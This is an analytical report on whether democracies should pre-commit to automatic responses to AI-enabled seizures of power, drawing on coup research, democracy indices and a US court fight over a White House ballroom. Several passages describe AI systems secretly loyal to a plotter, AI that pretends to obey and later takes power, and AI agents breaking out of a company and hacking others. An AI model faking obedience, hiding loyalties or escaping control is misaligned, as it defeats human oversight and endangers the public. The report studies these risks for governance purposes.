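# Should responses to AI-enabled entrenchment be automatic or deliberated?

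## The argument from speed and the terms it uses

Constitutions contain several means of removing or restraining a ruler who will not give up power, including elections, courts, legislatures, rival politicians and protest, but all of them take time. Constitutions have also depended informally on the soldiers, officials and technicians whose cooperation a ruler needs to override them, any of whom can refuse, stall or talk to the press. Advanced AI could weaken this check, because machines may come to do much of their work. A number of researchers therefore think AI could help a leader or small group secure power that nobody can later take away, and some think this could happen quickly.

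The expectation of speed leads to an argument that democracies should prepare their responses in advance. If a leader could complete such a seizure in weeks, a parliament that needs months to pass a law would act too late, and so would a court that needs a year to decide a case. A legislature would therefore adopt a rule in calm times under which certain measures take effect as soon as certain events occur, without anyone having to meet and decide. The argument is appealing, but it rests on several assumptions that are easy to miss when words like "coup" and "emergency" are used loosely.

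### The terms

*Entrenchment* is power secured so that elections, courts, rivals or protest can no longer remove or check its holder. A president who postpones elections indefinitely, appoints the judges who would hear the challenge and commands police willing to fire on crowds is entrenched. Winning three landslides in a row does not by itself entrench a president. *AI-enabled entrenchment* is entrenchment in which AI supplies the labour, speed, surveillance, force or persuasion that once needed many cooperating people. For example, a president might replace reluctant police officers with armed robots that obey only the presidential office.

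*Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* (Stead and Hobbs, 2026) uses a stricter definition with three conditions, all of which must be met. First, AI enables one actor or a small group to acquire power, whether economic, political, military or epistemic (control over what people know and believe). Second, the actor or group uses that power to severely disempower a majority of people. Third, the disempowerment becomes structurally entrenched, producing "a self-reinforcing order that cannot be meaningfully contested or reversed". A company that owns most of the world's AI chips meets only the first condition. A government that uses AI to repress most of its citizens, and then loses an election, meets the first two but not the third.

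Stead and Hobbs list several mechanisms that could make power permanent. A ruler with loyal AI systems no longer depends on the generals and senior officials who could once have mounted a challenge. Workers and soldiers replaced by machines can no longer resist by withholding their cooperation. A self-reinforcing lead in AI can keep rival countries or firms from catching up. Values built into AI systems can outlast the leader who chose them, and a society may come to depend on systems that it cannot switch off. Entrenchment as defined above corresponds roughly to the permanence part of their definition, but with a lower bar. A governor whose control of a single province can no longer be contested meets it, even though most of humanity is unaffected.

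*Warning time* is the time from the first sign others could detect until entrenchment is complete. If a ministry publishes a contract for an autonomous guard force on 1 March, and the force can hold the capital by 22 March, the warning time is three weeks, even if nobody reads the contract until the 20th. *Response time* is the time an institution needs to notice, convene, decide and have its decision carried out. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) gives an example from the Covid pandemic. The US drug regulator held a key meeting on emergency authorisation of the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine almost a month after the trial results came out, possibly because it must announce such meetings at least 15 days ahead.

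A *deliberative response* is a measure that people choose after the warning, by weighing the particular case. The Kennedy administration responded this way to the Cuban missile crisis in 1962. Robert Kennedy later wrote that a decision forced within twenty-four hours would have been "quite different and filled with far more risks" (quoted in MacAskill and Moorhouse). *The Chancellor Trap* (2026), a paper on officials who rely on AI-drafted files, argues for such delay more generally, on the grounds that governing depends on an interval between information and action in which people can weigh competing values and demand reasons.

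A *pre-commitment* is a decision made in advance about what to do if a stated condition is met. It may or may not take effect automatically. Several AI companies have made pre-commitments, pledging that if a model reaches a certain dangerous capability, a certain safeguard should be in place. In *Adaptive AI Laws*, the law professor Martin Skladany objects that these pledges carry no penalties and calls for legislation instead. An *automatic response* is a pre-committed measure that takes effect when its condition is met, without a new decision. One example from Skladany's proposal is a law passed today that would automatically start extra unemployment benefits if job losses mount.

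The remaining terms name the working parts of such a scheme.

- An *indicator* is an observable measure taken as evidence that entrenchment is under way, such as the share of a country's AI computing capacity that answers to one person's office.
- A *trigger* is the condition, usually an indicator reaching a stated level or a listed act, that sets off a response: that share passing one half, say, or a decree that postpones a national election.
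- The *executor* is the person, body or machine that carries the response out, for example the treasury official who stops a payment.
- A *false alarm* is a trigger that fires when no entrenchment is under way, as would happen if a government postponed a vote for two weeks after an earthquake and thereby set off a measure intended for usurpers.
- A *hold* is a temporary measure that freezes the existing state of affairs until someone decides. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), a proposal for legal controls on AI agents, includes a commercial version, in which software stops certain kinds of act and passes them to a responsible person for a decision.

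### Three distinctions

Pre-committed measures need not be automatic. A general staff may plan every step of an evacuation in advance, but nothing moves until a commander gives the order. Much of the appeal of automatic responses comes from the pre-commitment. Legislators can adopt the rule before they know whom it will affect, the public can read it, and officials can rehearse it. The only thing automation adds is that nobody makes a final decision, which saves time but also removes the last chance to notice a mistake.

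A fast response need not be automatic. Franklin Roosevelt closed every bank in the United States two days after taking office in March 1933, using wide discretion under a power that Congress had already delegated. *The Unitary Artificial Executive* (Rozenshtein, 2025), a lecture on AI and presidential power, cites the episode as part of a long growth of emergency authority. The episode also shows the difficulty of relying on one official to respond to entrenchment, because the person with the fastest powers is usually the head of government, who may also be the one seeking entrenchment. Automatic rules can also be slow. If a statute imposes a default rule once a regulator has missed a six-month deadline, the rule takes effect without a further decision, but only after six months.

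The most troublesome distinction is between warning time and the total duration of a seizure of power. A plot may take ten years and give one day's notice. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), a report from the research organisation Forethought, describes AI systems secretly loyal to one person, which could serve in an army for a long time before being ordered to act. Conversely, a government may weaken courts and newspapers over three years, with every step reported in the press. The objection that democracies have usually decayed over years therefore concerns total duration and leaves the warning time open. Likewise, rapid progress in AI alone does not show that the warning time would be short.

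In other cases, speed is not the main problem. Rose Hadshar, who co-wrote the Forethought report, said in a December 2025 interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi that gradual processes, such as growing economic inequality and an erosion of people's ability to understand events, could be as dangerous as a sudden grab for power. Signs of these processes may be visible for years. The more likely failure is that people see the signs but disagree about what they mean, and a faster response would not help with that.

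### The premises

Set out in full, the argument has six premises.

1. AI can shorten warning time to weeks or less.
2. Ordinary means cannot undo completed entrenchment.
3. Legislatures and courts cannot respond within that warning time.
4. An indicator can tell entrenchment from ordinary politics quickly and reliably enough.
5. The executor will be outside the entrencher's control.
6. Wrongful triggering costs less than responding late.

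Conclusion: responses to AI-enabled entrenchment must be automatic.

Only premises 1 to 3 concern speed. If they are true, a deliberative response will be permanently too late. It does not follow that an automatic response would do better. That depends on premises about what an indicator can reveal, who commands the executor and how much harm mistakes do, and someone convinced that AI will be fast can doubt all three. Speed may even make these premises harder to satisfy. An entrencher who can act faster than a parliament has a better chance of taking over the executor before the trigger fires, or of keeping the indicator just below its threshold.

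Premise 2 is nearly true by definition. If entrenchment means power that elections, courts, rivals and protest can no longer remove, then those means cannot undo it once it is complete. How often an attempt gets that far is a factual question. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of ways AI could lead to catastrophe, rightly argues that concentrated power does not by itself establish permanent disempowerment, and that anyone who predicts it must explain why the available correction mechanisms fail. Anyone relying on the premise must therefore show that recovery from a given kind of seizure is unlikely, which the definition alone does not establish.

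Premise 3 could mean that legislatures and courts are too slow as they now work, or that they would be too slow however anyone reformed them. The conclusion that responses *must* be automatic follows only from the second reading. O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter (2026), in *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law*, leave that reading open. They worry that government AI could act too quickly for courts to step in with an order. They also ask whether AI tools could help Congress negotiate and draft laws rapidly, and whether designers could make government AI comply with court orders automatically.

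The six premises also leave out the time an automatic response takes. Response time has four components: noticing, convening, deciding and carrying out. An automatic response removes convening and deciding, but something must still register the indicator and the executor must still act. If warning time is three weeks and reliable data on the indicator take a month to collect, the automatic measure also arrives too late. The argument works best when there is enough warning to measure and act but not enough to debate. With less warning than that, the only remedy is prevention, and Davidson and colleagues accordingly want their safeguards in place before AI systems can give meaningful help with a coup.

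Premise 4 is difficult because whoever writes a trigger must describe in advance a situation they have never seen. *Law at the Speed of AI* acknowledges that even a commercial contract can omit something that later proves relevant. Politics is less regular than commerce, and a would-be entrencher can read the trigger and plan around it.

The two harms compared in Premise 6 are closer than they look if one thinks only of tyrants, because a wrongful trigger may harm a lawful government or its lawful opponents. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) describes a related danger in automated law enforcement, where people who challenge a law by legal means could face sanctions before a court has heard them. Another incident from the Cuban missile crisis, which MacAskill and Moorhouse also mention, shows how human judgment can prevent harm when the alarm is false. A Soviet submarine captain, wrongly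 convinced that war had begun, was ready to fire a nuclear torpedo, and a fellow officer, Vasily Arkhipov, talked him out of it. An automatic launch rule would have given Arkhipov no chance to do so. The case is extreme because a torpedo cannot be recalled, whereas a suspended payment can resume, so the harm from a false alarm depends heavily on which measure the trigger releases.

### Who holds which parts

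Nobody appears to have defended the whole argument in print. Different people defend its parts, and most of those who favour automatic rules do not write about seizures of power.

Kornbluh (2026) clearly supports automatic legal rules. *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI*, dated 30 November, calls for a new expert agency with firm deadlines, and for default rules that take effect automatically if the agency misses them. But these defaults would bind AI companies and discipline their regulator. Their trigger, a missed deadline, is easy to check, so the proposal lends little support to premise 4. Skladany's contingent laws likewise respond to job losses or to the capabilities of AI models. In both schemes, an ordinary government that has not itself become the threat would carry out the rules.

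The premises about speed have far more supporters. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that AI-driven progress will require decisions much faster than existing institutions were designed to make them, with no time for extended deliberation. Davidson and colleagues note, in a footnote on how a company might amass industrial power, that antitrust suits often last many years and new legislation can take years too. Rozenshtein writes that in emergencies presidential action "completes before Congress can react", but his suggested remedies are mainly deliberative, such as requiring congressional authorisation before the executive deploys powerful AI systems. His closest proposal to an automatic response is that emergency declarations lapse after 30 or 60 days unless renewed. The LessWrong post *concentration risk is probably more important than alignment* holds that existing political correction mechanisms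 are "too slow or too capturable" to interrupt a concentration of power in time. The risk of capture also complicates the case for automatic responses, because their executor could be captured too.

In *Liberty by Design* (2025), the programmer Jordan Fisher comes closest to making the complete argument. Fisher writes that once an administration runs on AI, a month's delay might equal years of democratic subversion, so Congress must be able to quickly suspend payments for the executive's computing power. This is the reasoning of premises 1 and 3 almost word for word. However, Congress would still have to find unconstitutional conduct and then choose to use this power, whereas the argument from speed calls for a response that requires no decision.

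The argument from speed depends first on claims about AI itself, which are contested even among people who take the danger seriously. *Extreme power concentration*, a profile by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, warns that progress could become so rapid that elections come too seldom to have much influence, and that extreme concentration would probably be hard to reverse. It also acknowledges that power may stay distributed by default, because AI may turn out less capable than feared or because the people who hold power today, including voters, will fight to keep it.

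## How fast AI could make entrenchment, and whether it could be undone

Taking over a state has usually been slow because a plotter has to recruit helpers, keep them loyal, run a complicated operation with limited staff, and build enough force to deal with anyone who resists. Most of these steps also give someone a chance to notice. Premise 1, that AI can shorten warning time to weeks or less, relies on AI removing these causes of delay. Premise 2, that ordinary means cannot undo completed entrenchment, relies on much the same change, because the people a ruler needs to take power are also the people who can later desert.

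### Why seizures of power take time

Soldiers, officials and workers can refuse an order. Davidson and colleagues mention the Saturday Night Massacre of 1973, when the two most senior officials in the US Justice Department left office rather than dismiss the prosecutor investigating President Nixon. A third official carried out the order, but the refusals became national news. Refusals slow a plot down, and they are often the first sign of it that outsiders see.

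AI systems that obeyed one person would remove both effects. Davidson and colleagues do not expect such loyalty to arise by default, since lawmakers and the press would push for systems that follow the law, but they worry that it could arise through haste and confusion. In one of their scenarios, a military facing a dangerous rival rushes to replace soldiers with robots. The developers train the robots to obey both the law and the head of state without settling which comes first, so the robots carry out some illegal orders.

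The political scientist Seva Gunitsky describes the same problem from the ruler's side. Capable subordinates are best placed to mount a coup, so dictators tend to appoint loyal but mediocre people and govern badly as a result. Gunitsky (2026), in *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!*, summarises an argument made with the security expert Bruce Schneier that AI offers autocrats two ways to deal with this. They could watch their subordinates more closely, for example by having software flag a change in a local official's spending, or they could replace them with AI. Only replacement ends the need to recruit subordinates. Officials under closer surveillance are more frightened but can still refuse orders.

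Gunitsky doubts that the plan would go smoothly. The essay opens with a fable by Stanisław Lem about a king who mechanically extends himself through his whole capital until nobody is left to betray him. His dreams then begin to conspire. Davidson and colleagues raise a literal version of this worry, in which a plotter stages a successful coup using AI systems that only pretend to be obedient, and the systems later take power for themselves. The plotter's downfall would do little to help anyone else, and it would not lengthen the warning time.

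Staff time is another limit. Rozenshtein argues that human limitations constrained earlier expansions of presidential power and that AI removes those limitations. A president can sign an order in a minute, but people have to draft it, find the legal authority for it, check that hundreds of offices comply and answer the lawsuits. Davidson and colleagues make two separate estimates of how much of this labour AI could supply.

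The first concerns the number of AI workers. The research group Epoch AI estimates that by 2030 the largest AI company will have computing power equal to about 100 million of Nvidia's H100 chips. Each chip performs about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, so keeping them 40% busy would give the company roughly 10²³ operations a second. Estimates of the computation in a human brain run from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations a second, so the company could run between 1 million and 10 billion copies of an AI system that gets as much out of each operation as a brain does. Davidson and colleagues lean towards the upper end, partly because they read recent progress as evidence for the lower brain estimates and partly because they expect AI to find more efficient ways of running itself.

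These copies would work around the clock, almost five times as many hours a year as an American worker, so they would be equivalent to between 5 million and 50 billion people. About 20 million people work full-time in research and development worldwide.

The second calculation concerns speed. A system that thinks ten times as fast as a person, and works 24 hours a day instead of eight, does 30 human working days of thinking in a day. At a hundred times human speed, it does 300. Multiplying these figures by the number of copies in the first calculation would be a mistake, because those copies think at human speed. If the company ran each copy a hundred times faster on the same chips, it could run only 10,000 to 100 million of them.

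Even the low figures would give a president or chief executive more analysts than any government employs for such work. But some steps would still take time, such as shipping equipment across the country or waiting for a court to sit. Davidson and colleagues expect AI to take on physical work too, though they say robots would need significant technical progress to match people at every task. They cite a rough estimate that running a humanoid robot costs about $18 an hour and could cost less than $1 once factories make them in large numbers.

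The last source of delay is that a military buildup is hard to hide. Armies recruit, train and hold exercises, and arms factories employ people who may talk. AI could make a buildup less visible by automating research and production, which would leave fewer human witnesses. A plotter might also need no new force if AI systems already in service were secretly loyal to them. Controlling part of an army could be enough, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions that kept the rest from intervening.

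In April 2025 Davidson and colleagues thought it would be very difficult to build such a loyalty into a prominent AI system without anyone noticing. They expect it to become easier as AI takes over more of AI development, because fewer people would be in a position to notice. A recent episode shows how much can happen inside an AI company before outsiders learn of it. According to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien, 2026), a post marking a year since the book of that name, AI agents began breaking loose inside OpenAI in May 2026, soon reached the internet, and were hacking other companies by July. OpenAI gave its first, partial account at the end of July, and the public learned only in August that the situation was much worse than the company had implied. Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien campaign against building superhuman AI, and no human was plotting in this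 case. Still, about two months passed between the first breakouts and any public disclosure, and a plotter inside a company would have a strong reason to prolong the delay.

### Three tempos

People who write about AI and power have very different speeds in mind, and the table shows three. The warning times are rough and assume that what the third column describes already exists.

| Tempo | How power changes hands | What must exist first | Warning time |
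|---|---|---|---|
| Instantaneous | Control of systems already in use passes to one person or group | Armed forces or agencies that run largely on AI | Hours or none, if the loyalty was hidden |
| Rapid | One actor gains a sudden lead in AI and turns it into power | AI that does most of the work of improving AI | Weeks to months |
| Gradual | Institutions come to depend on people less and less | Cheap AI substitutes for most human work | Years |

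In an instantaneous coup, most of the preparation is finished before anyone could recognise it as a coup. The army has already bought AI systems that obey one person over the law, and that person only has to give the order. The public may have years to object if the purchase contract states whom the systems obey, but if the loyalty is hidden, there may be no sign until the day of the coup.

The US military is a long way from this condition. Jake Steckler, who commanded one of its helicopter companies, points out in *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios* (2026) that it has more than 2 million troops and roughly 750 bases abroad, and that people operate nearly all of its equipment, most of it offline. Steckler estimates that the company had about $400 million of equipment and that a swarm of AI agents could have disabled almost none of it, even if it controlled all of the internet and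 the power grid. Militaries also change slowly. Some US cavalry units still rode horses in the 1940s, and the Defense Department used 8-inch floppy disks in its nuclear command systems until 2019.

Steckler argues against the idea that rogue AI could overthrow a government by force, and only part of the argument applies to human plotters. Rogue AI would have to steal weapons, whereas a head of state can order them legally. But slow procurement applies to both. As long as replacing soldiers takes a decade of budgets, contracts and field tests, legislators have plenty of time to ask whom the replacements obey.

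Rapid entrenchment depends less on what armies have bought. Ajeya Cotra, who writes about AI risk, notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have been within a few months of one another in capability for the last couple of years. Cotra (2026) argues in *Could a company overpower nations?* that the same gap would matter much more once AI greatly accelerates AI research. If a company is three months ahead when AI makes research ten times faster, its lead becomes equal to two and a half years of progress at the old pace. Cotra thinks there is a good chance that a company with such a lead would quickly develop AI vastly more powerful than its competitors'.

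Cotra describes two ways in which this lead could become power over a state. Police and armed forces might come to rely on the company's AI to defend themselves against other AI, and the AI they rely on might be loyal to the company. Or the company might keep its best systems to itself and use them to develop weapons that threaten the US military. Secrecy would sharply cut the warning time, because outsiders cannot measure a lead in systems the company does not sell. Cotra therefore proposes making companies sell any model they use internally. Cotra also proposes making them train their models to obey the law and not the company. An outside body would need to check compliance with both requirements.

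James Tillman, in a November 2026 article in Forethought's *ForeWord* newsletter, gives a technical reason to expect faster advances at the top end. AI models do better on hard tasks when they can use more computation. In early reasoning models, the benefit stopped at about the largest amount the model had used per task in training. A model trained with at most 100,000 tokens of reasoning per task (a token is a short piece of text) would do no better with a million. Some recent models keep improving far beyond their training maximum. Tillman thinks AI companies began to master this only within the past year, and perhaps only in some fields.

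This makes warning time harder to judge. A tester with a modest budget may underestimate a model, because an actor who spends a thousand times as much per task may get much more capable work from the same software. That actor would not need to train a new model, which might attract attention, although whoever supplied the computing power could notice the bill. Tillman expects the largest gains in fields such as mathematics and hacking, where partial progress is easy to recognise. Political strategy has no such clear measure of progress, so the effect may be weaker there.

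In its purest form, gradual entrenchment has no plotter. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that economies, states and cultures have stayed roughly aligned with human interests because they needed people to function. A government that relies on taxes from wages has to care whether its citizens are healthy, educated and willing to work, but it would have much less reason to care if its revenue came mainly from taxes on AI profits.

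Kulveit and colleagues doubt that people would notice and stop the process, because the pressures behind it reinforce one another. Voters might try to use the state to protect jobs, but companies that profit from replacing workers would use the money to influence the state and public opinion, which would let them replace more. Managers and governments that held back would fall behind those that did not. Over time, Kulveit and colleagues argue, people could lose their influence over these systems without anyone having planned it, and the loss could be effectively irreversible.

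An automatic trigger would have little to respond to in this case, because no single act marks the change the way a decree dissolving parliament would. A legislature could write a rule that takes effect when, say, half of all tax revenue comes from AI companies, but nobody would have done anything on that day that a measure could stop. The outcome also doesn't quite fit this report's definition of entrenchment, because no particular person or group has to end up holding the power. In a version Hadshar described to Qureshi, a particular group does end up holding it, as an elite with access to very powerful AI gains control without a coup or any dramatic end to democracy.

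### Which routes are most likely

*Paths to extreme power concentration* (2026), by the pseudonymous author nonplus and also published in Forethought's newsletter, estimates the probability of each main route and puts the overall chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future at about 23%. This figure assumes that superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, arrives this century and that developers work out how to make AI do what its controllers intend. Someone who thought there was a 50% chance that both assumptions hold would have to halve it.

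More than half of the 23% involves a head of government. The two largest routes are an autocracy that overtakes the democracies in AI and an elected leader who teams up with a leading AI company. Routes that involve only a company leader add up to about 8%, mainly because nonplus expects a company's government to notice its growing power and be able to intervene. Cotra is less confident that the government would notice in time or still be able to intervene.

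The figures combine nonplus's intuitive estimates with a simple model whose inputs are more detailed intuitive estimates. The model keeps the estimates consistent with one another but cannot make them accurate. In *We're all going to die?* (2026), Gunitsky criticizes the odds that technology executives give for human extinction, arguing that percentages for unprecedented threats create an illusion of precision because there are no past cases from which to work out the odds. The criticism applies equally here. The ranking of the routes is more useful than the numbers, though it is also one person's judgment.

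The ranking complicates the argument from speed. If the greatest danger is a foreign autocracy that wins the AI race, no domestic trigger will help, because the courts and legislators who might have set one up are in another country. If it is an elected leader, that leader commands most of the people who would carry out an automatic response. And nonplus's headline figures are about who ends up in control, so they don't show that the warning time would be weeks.

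### How fast democracies decline without advanced AI

The United States is a recent and unusually fast case of democratic decline. The V-Dem Institute at the University of Gothenburg scores countries from 0 to 1 on a liberal democracy index that combines the quality of elections with the strength of checks on the executive. The US score fell by 24% in one year, a speed that Nord, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Democracy Report 2026*, describe as unprecedented in modern history. They put the country back at its 1965 level and no longer class it as a liberal democracy. The score for Congress's ability to constrain the president fell by a third in 2025, more than any other component, while the scores for elections held steady. The scores depend on experts' judgments, which other scholars dispute.

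In *U.S. Democratic Backsliding in Comparative Perspective*, published by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Carrier and Carothers (2025) compare the first seven months of President Trump's second term with the experience of Brazil, Ecuador, El Salvador, Hungary, India, Poland and Türkiye. They found that the administration had moved faster than most of these governments and had pressured many checks on its power at once, while other leaders often weakened them one by one. But they judged the damage less severe than in most of the other countries, because the administration had not made the deep institutional changes seen in many of them.

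The administration defends these actions as lawful. Under the theory of the unitary executive, the Constitution gives the president control of the whole executive branch, including agencies that Congress meant to be independent, so a president who dismisses their members is using an existing power. Trump and his allies also argue that Congress unjustly took away the president's power to withhold funds in 1974. The White House has called rulings against it judicial overreach, and the vice president has said that judges may not control the executive's legitimate power. But Carrier and Carothers report that Congress's auditors found three violations of the 1974 law.

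Whoever is right, this record gives little support to premise 1. The events happened without AI of the kind Davidson and colleagues describe, and even the fastest decline took many months, through orders and lawsuits that newspapers reported as they came. Congress had time to act. Carrier and Carothers attribute its inaction to the general acquiescence of Republican members, and an earlier warning will not make a legislature act sooner if its majority does not want to act. The case shows that a determined government can move much faster than most earlier examples would suggest, and AI labour could speed it up further.

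### Whether it could be undone

Researchers at V-Dem call it a "U-turn" when a country becomes less democratic and then recovers. Of the 18 countries that were becoming more democratic in 2025, ten were on U-turns, including all three that joined the list that year. Brazil began one in 2023. Of the 44 countries that were becoming more autocratic, 20 were losing recent democratic gains, and Nord and colleagues cite Zambia as an example of how fragile a recovery can be.

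These counts show that reversal is common, but not how likely it is. To calculate the odds, a researcher would have to follow every decline from its start and count how many ended in recovery. Nord and colleagues report that when an autocracy begins to democratise, it succeeds in about 70% of cases. This is encouraging, but the figure leaves out the autocracies that never begin to democratise, which matter most for premise 2.

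Brazil was also never fully entrenched in the sense used here, because its president lost an election and left office. The record is therefore good evidence that countries can recover from serious damage to democracy, but much weaker evidence about what happens once elections, courts, rivals and protest have all stopped working.

AI could also make past recoveries a poor guide. They have needed officials willing to count votes honestly, soldiers unwilling to fire, or workers willing to strike, but a ruler with loyal AI would no longer depend on any of these people. Davidson and colleagues think such a ruler could replace even the allies who had helped in the coup. But they also think that if the ruler controlled only one country, other states could prevent permanent rule, unless they had bound themselves by treaty not to interfere.

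AI might also strengthen the opposition. Page (2026), in *AI and democracy*, suggests that citizens could use AI agents to check politicians' claims against the evidence and the politicians' past statements, which now takes time and expertise. That would help most before entrenchment is complete, while voters can still act on what they learn. Afterwards, a ruler able to replace the army could probably decide which AI agents the public may use.

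### How far the premises hold

Premise 2 is strongest where AI has already replaced the people whose cooperation a ruler needs. Until then, the ordinary ways of removing a ruler may be damaged but still work, as they did in Brazil, and moving very fast does not by itself make a leader permanent. AI that could fully replace those people is still a forecast. AI is improving fast enough to take that forecast seriously, but armies and ministries adopt new technology much more slowly than AI companies develop it.

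Premise 1 holds for the instantaneous tempo if the loyalty is hidden, but an automatic response would not help, because a trigger needs some sign to react to. The premise fails for the gradual tempo, where there are years of warning. The argument from speed is most plausible for the rapid tempo. An outsider might have a few weeks between learning of a company's or a government's sudden lead and finding that nobody could contest it. For this to happen, AI would have to accelerate its own development sharply, the leader would have to use better software to gain control of a state before the state reacted, and the lead would have to become visible early enough for anyone to respond. The evidence from late 2026 supports rapid progress in AI, but it is much less informative about how quickly a leader could gain control of a state.

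## How long legislatures and courts take to respond

According to premise 3 of the argument from speed, legislatures and courts always need months to act. If so, a few weeks' warning would be useless. Recent cases offer evidence for and against the premise. In the United States, a lawsuit over a single building has run for almost a year while the building went up. In South Korea, parliament voted down martial law less than three hours after it was declared.

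The difference is easier to explain if response time is split into four stages: noticing the problem, convening, deciding, and carrying out the decision. A court cannot convene on a matter until somebody sues, and in US federal courts that person must have *standing*, meaning a concrete personal injury from the act and not just an objection to it. Carrying out the decision then depends on whether the losing side obeys and whether a higher court suspends the order while it considers an appeal.

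The two main US cases below are useful because an executive moved quickly, opponents went to court, and the records date most of the steps. Neither is an example of entrenchment, since building a ballroom, for example, does not make a president harder to vote out.

### The White House ballroom

On 31 July 2025 the White House announced a 90,000-square-foot ballroom, paid for with private donations, on the site of its East Wing. Judges Millett and Garcia (2026), in *National Trust for Historic Preservation v. National Park Service*, recount what followed. The National Park Service, which looks after the White House grounds, concluded in August that the project would permanently harm the historic landscape, but did not publish its assessment. On 20 October President Trump announced on social media that work had begun, and within three days a crew had demolished the East Wing. The National Trust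 for Historic Preservation, a membership organisation chartered by Congress, asked the Park Service to pause the project but got no reply. It sued on 12 December, relying partly on a 1912 law that forbids any new structure on federal parkland in Washington without the express authority of Congress.

The trial judge took only five days to refuse the Trust's request for an emergency halt. The government's lawyers had said that above-ground work would not start before April and that nothing irreversible was happening below ground. On 26 February the judge refused a second request, for a reason unrelated to whether the ballroom was lawful. The government had said that the office running the president's residence was in charge of the project, and that office probably did not count as an agency under the statute the Trust had relied on. The Trust added new claims and asked again on 5 March. The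 government, which had earlier said that the Park Service had no role in directing the project, now argued that the Park Service's own powers authorised it. On 31 March the judge issued an injunction ordering construction to stop.

The injunction never halted the work. The judge suspended it for 14 days so that the government could appeal, and the appeals court extended the suspension until 17 April while the judge clarified an exception for security measures. President Trump had read that exception as permission to carry on. The Department of Justice asked the judge to adopt the same reading, arguing that the whole project served national security (*Defendants' Response to Motion for Clarification*, 2026). The judge refused, and on 16 April issued a revised order that allowed underground work but barred construction of the ballroom itself. The next day the appeals court suspended that order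 too. On 7 August it upheld the injunction by two votes to one, but left it suspended for another 14 days. When that period ended, Chief Justice Roberts suspended it again, and on 31 August the Supreme Court voted five to four to keep it suspended while the court considers the case.

The lawsuit came 134 days after the announcement, and the first injunction came 109 days after the lawsuit. The Supreme Court ruled 153 days after the injunction, so the longest delay came after a judge had already decided that construction should stop.

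Construction advanced during those last 153 days. Above-ground work had not begun when the judge first ordered a halt, according to Heuer, Casassa and colleagues (2026) in *Opposition to Petitioners' Application for a Stay*, the Trust's brief to the Supreme Court. They quote government filings from August that describe 250 people working 20 hours a day, seven days a week, and a project "beyond the point" of return. The filings also state that the concrete is of a kind used in nuclear power plants and that the structure would soon be "virtually impossible to deconstruct". Heuer and colleagues present these statements as an admission that the harm to their client was irreversible, while the government used them to argue that a court should no longer intervene. PBS News reported that, according to court documents, the framework was due to be finished in November 2026 and the whole building in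 August 2028.

### The government's defence of speed

The government's lawyers deny that the executive was racing the courts. Solicitor General D. John Sauer (2026) wrote in *Reply in Support of Application for Stay* that it had raced to outrun extraordinary threats to the president's security. The project includes an underground military complex, and the secretary of the army attested that the ballroom's height and mass were crucial for shielding it from attack. Senior intelligence officials warned that a long construction period would give foreign agents more time to study the site. The Secret Service would also have difficulty protecting an unfinished 70-foot structure, which could become unstable.

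Sauer also argued that the project was lawful. One statute refers to "alteration" and "improvement" of the president's residence, and another gives the Park Service broad powers over national parks. Earlier presidents had not needed specific approval to build on the White House grounds, and donations had paid for President Ford's swimming pool. Sauer defended the pace of construction by pointing out that the courts had allowed work to continue through four months of suspensions and that the government had always been open about how fast it was building.

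That last point is strong, because judges who wanted to keep their options open could have left the injunction in force while they deliberated. Instead, the judges suspended it. The security argument is harder to judge. As Roberts noted in dissent, the government told the trial judge in January that security concerns about the underground work were independent of the ballroom above. The trial judge also read classified evidence and found that an injunction would not endanger national security. But five members of the Supreme Court accepted the later declarations, and courts usually defer to military and intelligence officials on such questions.

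The Supreme Court decided *National Park Service v. National Trust for Historic Preservation* (2026) mainly on standing. The Trust had relied on one member, the architectural historian Alison Hoagland, who regularly visits the area and said the ballroom would spoil the White House for her. The majority held that this was probably distaste, not a concrete injury, and that if it counted as one, almost anyone could challenge almost any government project. It did "not pass upon the legality" of the construction. Roberts, joined by three colleagues, thought the construction was probably unlawful and Hoagland's injury was real. Earlier cases had treated the wish to see a particular animal as an interest courts could protect, and Roberts saw no reason to treat a historic building differently.

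Whether the ballroom went up depended more on who may sue and whether an order applies during an appeal than on how long judges deliberated. Even if every court had ruled within a day, the Trust would have lost on the majority's view, because it was probably not entitled to sue. On the dissenters' view, an injunction in force from 31 March would have kept the ballroom from rising above the ground.

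The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump's 'lightning speed' outpaces the courts* reports that Judge Millett, in the appeals court, asked whether courts would be powerless if the government quickly bulldozed the Statue of Liberty. A government lawyer replied, "I think that's right, yes". Sauer later told the Supreme Court that plenty of people could sue in that case, such as someone who ran boats to Ellis Island. A would-be entrencher might find that distinction useful, because an act that harms the whole public a little, without harming anyone in particular, is the hardest kind to bring before a judge.

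Samuel Bray, a law professor at the University of Chicago, defends this restraint. He told the Inquirer that people obey courts' judgments even in the bitterest disputes, and that this unusual power comes with constraints. Judges cannot go looking for cases and can decide only those in which the plaintiff has a real stake. Bray argues that their legitimacy depends in the long run on keeping to this role whatever the consequences.

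This is a serious objection to having courts move faster and further. An injunction against a president works only if officials obey it, and they might stop obeying judges they saw as politicians. But Bray's argument has a drawback when the act is irreversible and nobody qualifies to sue. The 1912 law is a pre-commitment with an unusually clear condition, since anyone can see whether a building is going up and whether Congress has approved it. But no official has to halt the work if Congress hasn't approved it, and Sauer argued that Congress had deliberately left such disputes to politics by not giving private citizens a right to enforce the law.

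Before the November 2026 elections, The Philadelphia Inquirer wrote that a Democratic majority in either house of Congress might challenge the ballroom project in court or through legislation, but almost surely too late. Law360's *Trump Asks High Court To Make Ballroom Decision Permanent* reports that President Trump has asked the Supreme Court to make its temporary order permanent without further litigation.

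### Access to Social Security records

The dispute over Social Security records is a closer match for the speeds that worry people who write about AI, because software can copy a database in minutes, while a building takes months to put up.

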